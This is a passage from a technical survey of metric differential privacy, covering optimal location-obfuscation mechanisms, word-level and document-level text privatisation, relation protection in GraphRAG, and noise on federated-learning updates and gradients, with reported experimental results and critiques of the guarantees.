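Σ π(x) · k(x, z) · d(x, z)

over all mechanisms whose probabilities are non-negative, add up to 1 for each x, and satisfy

k(x, z) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x')) · k(x', z) for all x, x' and z.

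The problem is linear in its unknowns, so standard linear programming software can find the optimum. If the estimate π of the user's habits is wrong or out of date, the reports become less useful, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

The difficulty is the number of constraints. The privacy condition applies to every ordered pair of different locations and every output, so the 81 squares of the small grid already produce 81 × 80 × 81 = 524,880 constraints. Doubling the number of locations multiplies this number by about eight.

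Many of the constraints are unnecessary. If one location lies exactly between two others, the constraint for the outer pair follows from the constraints for the two closer pairs. Bordenabe and colleagues extend this idea by keeping only the constraints for pairs linked in a network, where the route between any two locations is at most δ times as long as the straight line. Imposing ε/δ instead of ε on each link then guarantees ε for every pair. In a test on 50 popular areas of Beijing, setting δ to 1.05 reduced the number of constraints from 87,250 to 25,551. Raising δ to 1.2 increased the median error only from 0.946 to 1.018 kilometres. With 75 locations, the fastest exact solution took 29 minutes, and setting δ to 1.1 reduced this to 55 seconds.

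The optimal mechanism has another advantage when the adversary, like the user, measures error by distance. Remapping its reports cannot bring them closer to the truth on average, because the remapped mechanism would still satisfy the guarantee and would be more accurate than the optimum, which is impossible. However, a large average error does not by itself ensure privacy. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017) observe in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a mechanism can achieve a large average error by alternating between the exact location and a faraway point. Geo-indistinguishability rules out such a mechanism.

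Linear programming still handles far fewer locations than the half-million cells of the elastic metric. Xie and colleagues found in 2025 that optimisation methods remained limited to small sets of locations, although researchers had begun to split large programs into smaller ones that they could solve separately. Qiu (2026), in *Interpolation-Based Optimization for Enforcing ℓp-Norm Metric Differential Privacy*, points out that coarse grids also weaken privacy for two people who are a few metres apart but on either side of a cell boundary. The program uses the distance between the centres of their cells, so it permits far more distinguishability than their real distance allows.

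Qiu's method optimises the output probabilities only at the corners of the cells. For a location inside a cell, it interpolates the logarithms of those probabilities, one coordinate at a time, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each coordinate gets a share of ε, and for straight-line distance the squares of the shares must add up to at most ε². Qiu tested the method on the road networks of three cities, checking the guarantee on 1,000 sampled locations. The table gives results for ε = 1 per kilometre, scaled so that the average loss of planar Laplace noise is 100.

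| | Rome | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Planar Laplace with remapping | 42 | 45 | 28 |
| Interpolation | 40 | 37 | 25 |
| Linear program on a grid | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Violations by the linear program | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The other three methods had no violations, so some of the linear program's lower loss comes from weaker privacy. Interpolation was also faster, about 40 times in Rome and 1.4 times in London. In Rome and New York, it was modestly more accurate than remapping, which is much simpler.

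### How much protection the numbers give

Oya and colleagues argue that researchers adopted geo-indistinguishability for its appealing form without asking how much privacy typical values of ε provide. They translate the guarantee into an adversary's chance of error. Suppose the adversary knows that the user is at one of two equally likely places, a distance d apart, and picks the likelier one after seeing the report. The chance of error is the smaller of the two output probabilities divided by their sum. Since the larger is at most e^(εd) times the smaller, this chance is at least

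1 / (1 + e^(εd)).

The two statements are equivalent. In the running example, the minimum at 200 metres is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The adversary would be wrong half the time without the report, but an unlucky report can make them 80% sure which of the two places is right, which is less protection than "indistinguishable" suggests.

Stronger protection makes the reported location less accurate. To guarantee an error of at least 0.4 at 200 metres, planar Laplace noise has to move the location by one kilometre on average, and by more than 2.3 kilometres 5% of the time. Oya and colleagues attribute this to a difference between locations and databases. One person barely changes a count over many people, so a level of 0.01 reduces the count's accuracy only slightly. A location report depends entirely on one person, and the same level at 100 metres would require moving the location by 20 kilometres on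 average.

They also compared planar Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and with noise spread evenly over a disc. At the same average displacement, both alternatives gave the adversary a higher average chance of error at every distance where any of the three offered meaningful privacy. Both also produced fewer very large displacements.

Unlike planar Laplace noise, the alternatives still don't guarantee a minimum chance of error for every report. With Gaussian noise, a reported point far out on one side can make it nearly certain which of two places the user was in. With a disc, a point that only one of the places could have produced makes it certain. Planar Laplace noise also limits how far any report can shift the odds between two places, whatever the adversary believed beforehand, but its minimum chance of error applies only when the two places start out equally likely.

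How much the noise affects a service also depends on the application. With remapping, the average error needed for the 0.4 guarantee falls from 1,000 to roughly 600 metres, although the error still exceeds about two kilometres 5% of the time. A restaurant search can compensate for the error by downloading results for a larger area. By the method of Andrés and colleagues, the 0.4 guarantee would require a search radius of about 2.6 kilometres and roughly 2.5 MB of extra data in Paris, and the user would still get the complete list of nearby restaurants 95% of the time. Oya and colleagues themselves mention using more bandwidth as a possible solution. They want geo-indistinguishability to be configured carefully, not abandoned. The configuration also has to account for the number of reports, since after five from the same café, the minimum chance of error in the running example drops from 20%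 to 0.1%.

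## Text, data collection and machine learning

People can judge whether hiding their location within 200 metres gives them enough privacy. Words, images and model updates have no familiar measure of distance, so researchers represent them as vectors and use the distance between the vectors. The d-privacy inequality still applies, but vectors with many coordinates need much more noise.

### Replacing words one at a time

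An embedding assigns each word a vector, often with 50 or more coordinates, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Feyisetan and colleagues (2020) used embeddings to make a text private one word at a time. Their method looks up a word's vector, adds planar Laplace noise extended to more dimensions, and outputs the word whose vector is nearest to the result. Finding the nearest word doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it requires only the noisy vector.

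The method often returns the original word when few other words lie near it. Galli, Biswas and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* that in n dimensions this noise has an average length of n/ε and a variance of (n + 1)/ε² along any one direction. With 50 dimensions and ε = 10, the standard deviation along one direction is 0.71. A word one unit away can replace the original if the noise moves the vector at least half a unit towards it, which happens about 24% of the time. For a word four units away, the chance is about 0.3%. An unusual word with no close neighbours may therefore remain unchanged, even if it identifies the author. The guarantee allows this because its level for words four units apart is 40 (ε times the distance).

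The exponential mechanism skips the noisy vector and draws the output directly from a fixed list of words. If x is the original word, it chooses w with probability

e^(−ε·d(x, w)/2) / Σ e^(−ε·d(x, w')/2),

where the sum runs over the whole list. The exponent is halved because the sum depends on x. Empty space around a word no longer absorbs the noise, and many distant words can together outweigh the original. At a large ε, though, an isolated word still usually survives. Xie and colleagues describe a truncated version by Carvalho and colleagues (2021) that adjusts the noise to how densely words are packed around the original.

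Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2019) protect whole documents. They define the distance between two documents as the smallest total distance, measured between word embeddings, needed to move the words of one onto the words of the other. The method ignores word order and outputs a collection of words rather than readable prose. Software can still identify the document's topic from these words, but the added noise makes the author harder to recognise.

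### What word replacement leaves exposed

When a mechanism treats each word separately, the levels add up over the text. For two 100-word texts whose corresponding words are 3 units apart on average, the total is 300ε. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, object that the metric hides this growth, since ε stays the same however long the text is. They imagine two authors, one who puts "today" at the start of a sentence and one who puts it at the end. This clue to authorship is the same whatever the sentence's length, but the distance is likely to be greater for a longer sentence, because moving "today" shifts more words. An observer can always tell texts of different lengths apart, because the output has as many words as the input.

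The mechanism also chooses each replacement independently of the surrounding words, so it can put an adjective where a noun belongs. Mattern and colleagues applied the method of Feyisetan and colleagues to 1,000 randomly selected words, and 17.3% changed to a different word class at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. Sentence structure otherwise stays the same, and earlier research had shown that syntax alone can identify authors.

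Mattern and colleagues then tested anonymity on 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific IMDb users. As attackers, they trained two versions of BERT, an early language model, to name the author of a review. One was trained on original reviews and the other on reviews that the mechanism had altered. They measured how useful the altered reviews still were by having a separate classifier judge whether each one was positive. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing.

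| | Author, trained on original reviews | Author, trained on altered reviews | Sentiment, trained on altered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GloVe embedding, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| GloVe embedding, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| GloVe embedding, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Poincaré embedding, ε = 8 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 0.1 per word | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

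The second column matters most, because anyone who knows the mechanism can generate altered text to train on. With the GloVe embedding, no setting both hid the author well and kept the sentiment. Mattern and colleagues instead proposed paraphrasing the text with GPT-2, a small language model, and drawing each new word by the exponential mechanism. At a similar level of anonymity, the paraphrases preserved more of the sentiment and were far more fluent. The privacy loss still grows with every word of output, but a paraphrase can change the length and structure of a sentence. Both BERT and GPT-2 are weak by the standards of 2026, so these scores are poor evidence of how a current attacker or paraphraser would perform.

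### Comparing ε across embeddings

The table also shows that the same ε can give different levels of protection under different embeddings. At ε = 8, the attacker did much better against the Poincaré embedding, which places words in a curved space that reflects hierarchies, such as "dog" being a kind of "animal". One reason is that this embedding covered only about 10,000 words and omitted very common ones such as "the". Mattern and colleagues left the missing words unchanged, which breaks the guarantee.

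The two values of ε would not be comparable even if both embeddings covered every word. Doubling all the coordinates of an embedding leaves the same words close together but doubles every distance, so the same ε allows twice the level. Scaling all vectors to the same length removes this problem, but two embeddings can still place different words close together. Stating the level for particular pairs, such as two illnesses or two cities, would be more informative.

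Embedding distance measures how similarly people use words, which may not match what a writer wants to hide. Replacing one illness with another can conceal a diagnosis but still reveal that the text is about illness. Writing style can also reveal personal details. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, cite research that predicted an author's gender with about 80% accuracy from simple features of vocabulary and grammar. They describe the protection for text as plausible deniability, meaning that an attacker may extract a keyword but can't be sure it was in the original. Word replacement offers this for individual words, but if a person publishes a hundred posts, the privacy losses for all the words add up.

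### Prompts and knowledge graphs

Researchers have since applied d-privacy to larger units of text and to the material that people give to language models. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* lists two mechanisms from 2025, one for sentence embeddings and one that uses substitutes written by a language model. It also describes a system for prompts that combines d-privacy with format-preserving encryption of sensitive values.

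The paper's own mechanism, RelGuard, protects relationships in documents, such as "Alice works for Company B". Some question-answering systems extract such relationships into a graph and retrieve facts from it, and an attacker can try to rebuild the graph by asking questions. RelGuard alters the documents before the system builds the graph. A language model extracts the relationships and, for each one, proposes ten relations that suit the two entities, such as "founded" or "invests in". The exponential mechanism picks one of the ten or deletes the relationship, and RelGuard rewrites the document to match. The metric is half the straight-line distance between two relations' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, so it never exceeds 1.

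In one test, an automated attack queried a retrieval system that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine how much the attack recovered with how often it was right.

| | Relation recovered | Connection recovered | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84 | 90 | 49 |
| RelGuard, ε = 5 | 41 | 83 | 45 |
| RelGuard, ε = 0.1 | 25 | 59 | 45 |

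Four earlier defences, including instructing the model not to disclose retrieved content, left the relation score at 80 or above. RelGuard did much better, but the attack still recovered some relations even at ε = 0.1, where RelGuard chooses almost at random. This may be because the rest of the document is unchanged and reveals them. The formal guarantee compares only documents that connect the same pairs of entities and have the same surrounding text, so it protects the nature of each relationship but not its existence. The privacy levels add up over all the relationships in a document.

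### Collecting statistics from individuals

When a company collects statistics under local differential privacy, the noise in each report has to hide every possible value equally well. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Pazii (2018) proposed using d-privacy instead for values with a natural distance between them, such as locations or energy consumption, and found that the statistics were much more accurate.

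d-privacy can give more accurate averages than local differential privacy because it allows less noise. Suppose 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100 each report their age to a company with Laplace noise added. For ages twenty years apart, d-privacy at 0.1 per year gives the same guarantee as local differential privacy at ε = 2, but the noise has a scale of 10 years under d-privacy and 50 years under local differential privacy. When the company averages the reports, the noise shifts the result by about 0.14 years under d-privacy and 0.71 years under local differential privacy.

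The advantage of d-privacy depends on the question, and local differential privacy is more accurate for fine detail. Suppose the company wants to know what share of people are exactly 40. Under local differential privacy, each device can report the true age with probability 6.9% and each other age with probability 0.9%. If ages are evenly spread, the estimated share is typically off by 1.7 percentage points after correcting for the noise. Under d-privacy, with geometric noise at 0.1 per year, the typical error after the equivalent correction is about 25 points, because the mechanism has to make 40 hard to tell from 39 and 41. Both guarantees cover one report from one person.

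### Noise on model updates

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and the participants train it on their own data and return the new parameters. These parameters can leak private data, because an attacker can search for the inputs that would have produced them.

Galli and colleagues add Laplace noise to the parameters before they leave the participant, with straight-line distance between parameter vectors as the metric. This makes similar vectors hard to tell apart, while the server can still recognise groups of participants with different kinds of data and train a separate model for each group. For a model with n parameters, they set

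ε = n/(ν·δ),

where δ is the length of the participant's update and ν controls the amount of noise. Two parameter vectors that are δ apart then have a level of n/ν in each round.

They tested the method on US hospital charges, using a model with only 11 parameters. With ν = 3 and five groups, the level was 3.7 per round. Over the whole training, it added up to 8.4 for the median healthcare provider and 36.7 for the most exposed one. Prediction errors grew with the noise and were lowest with five or seven groups.

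Large models are much harder to protect, because the level grows with the number of parameters. For a model with 1.2 million parameters on a handwriting task, accuracy was 83.5% at ν = 3, compared with 83.2% without noise, but the level was about 400,000 per round. Galli and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is practically meaningless. They found that the Deep Leakage from Gradients attack failed to reconstruct images once ν reached 1, even under conditions that favoured the attacker. This is useful evidence about one attack, but a better attack might succeed.

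The guarantee also has a gap for small models. The proof assumes a fixed ε, but the method calculates ε from the participant's own update, so the amount of noise depends on the secret. If two possible updates have different lengths, the ratio of their output densities grows without limit as the output moves away from the model. Fixing ε in advance would solve this, but the guarantee would still cover only small changes to a parameter vector, with no particular distance corresponding to one person or record.

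### Noise on the direction of learning

*Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning* (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) protects individual training records. Training calculates a gradient for each record, a vector that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. A common private method adds Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to push the gradient in any direction. Faustini and colleagues instead scale each gradient to length 1 and replace it with a random vector of the same length, drawn with density proportional to e^(ε·cos θ), where θ is the angle from the true gradient. The metric is the angle between gradients. Since two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart in a straight line, one use of the mechanism also satisfies standard differential privacy with a parameter of 2ε for any change to one record.

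The two kinds of noise give different guarantees for the same ε, so Faustini and colleagues compared them by running attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a simple image network had an accuracy of 52.2% without noise. At ε = 1, Gaussian noise lowered this to 37.4%, while directional noise lowered it only to 50.7%. With either kind of noise, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data did little better than chance. Attempts to reconstruct images from gradients had slightly larger errors with directional noise. On a dataset of clothing images, neither method was clearly better for this network.

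Two problems make the stated guarantee hard to interpret. Raising ε from 1 to 500 changed the accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, so ε is a poor indicator of the noise's effect. The proof also assumes that each record appears in only one batch, which is true of a single pass through the data. But the networks in the accuracy tests were trained for between 25 and 90 passes, and the privacy loss adds up with each one.

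### A limit on reconstruction

Experiments cannot rule out a stronger attack, but a proof can. Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, consider an adversary who knows every training record except one and receives several models, each produced by running the private training process independently on the same data. Under d-privacy, with ε per unit of distance between records, guaranteeing an average squared error of at most β² requires a number of models at least proportional to

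D/(ε²·β²),

where D measures the size of the data space and grows with its number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about four times as many models, much as an adversary needs four times as many noisy location reports to halve the error of their average.

Under standard differential privacy, the required number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of 1/β. For precise reconstruction, this can be much smaller than under metric differential privacy, because the standard definition doesn't require close values to be harder to tell apart than distant ones. The theorem applies to a single record, whose exact value is better protected than its rough value. It omits constant factors, and Mukherjee and Lokam do not measure the accuracy of a model with this protection.

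### Sharing parts of images

Participants in federated learning often have different kinds of data, which makes the shared model less accurate. *FedXDS* addresses this by having them share parts of their images. The method scores how much each pixel contributed to a model's prediction, keeps the most important pixels, blanks out the rest, and adds Gaussian noise. The metric is the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two images. On CIFAR-10 with ten participants, accuracy was 83.5% at ε = 20 and 80.1% at ε = 5, compared with 72.9% for ordinary federated learning.

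The guarantee is meant to cover small changes to one image, since the level is ε times the distance between images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one of this size are about 55 apart, which gives a level of 277 at ε = 5. The supplement's claim of a factor of e^ε for any two images can hold only for images at most 1 apart. Participants also share each image's label without noise.

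The proof is incomplete even for small changes. It assumes that the software keeps the same pixels in both images, but the software selects pixels separately for each image. Two nearly identical images can therefore end up with different pixels selected, and be further apart after the selection than before it. Using the same selection for every image would repair the proof, but the method could then no longer pick out what matters in each one.
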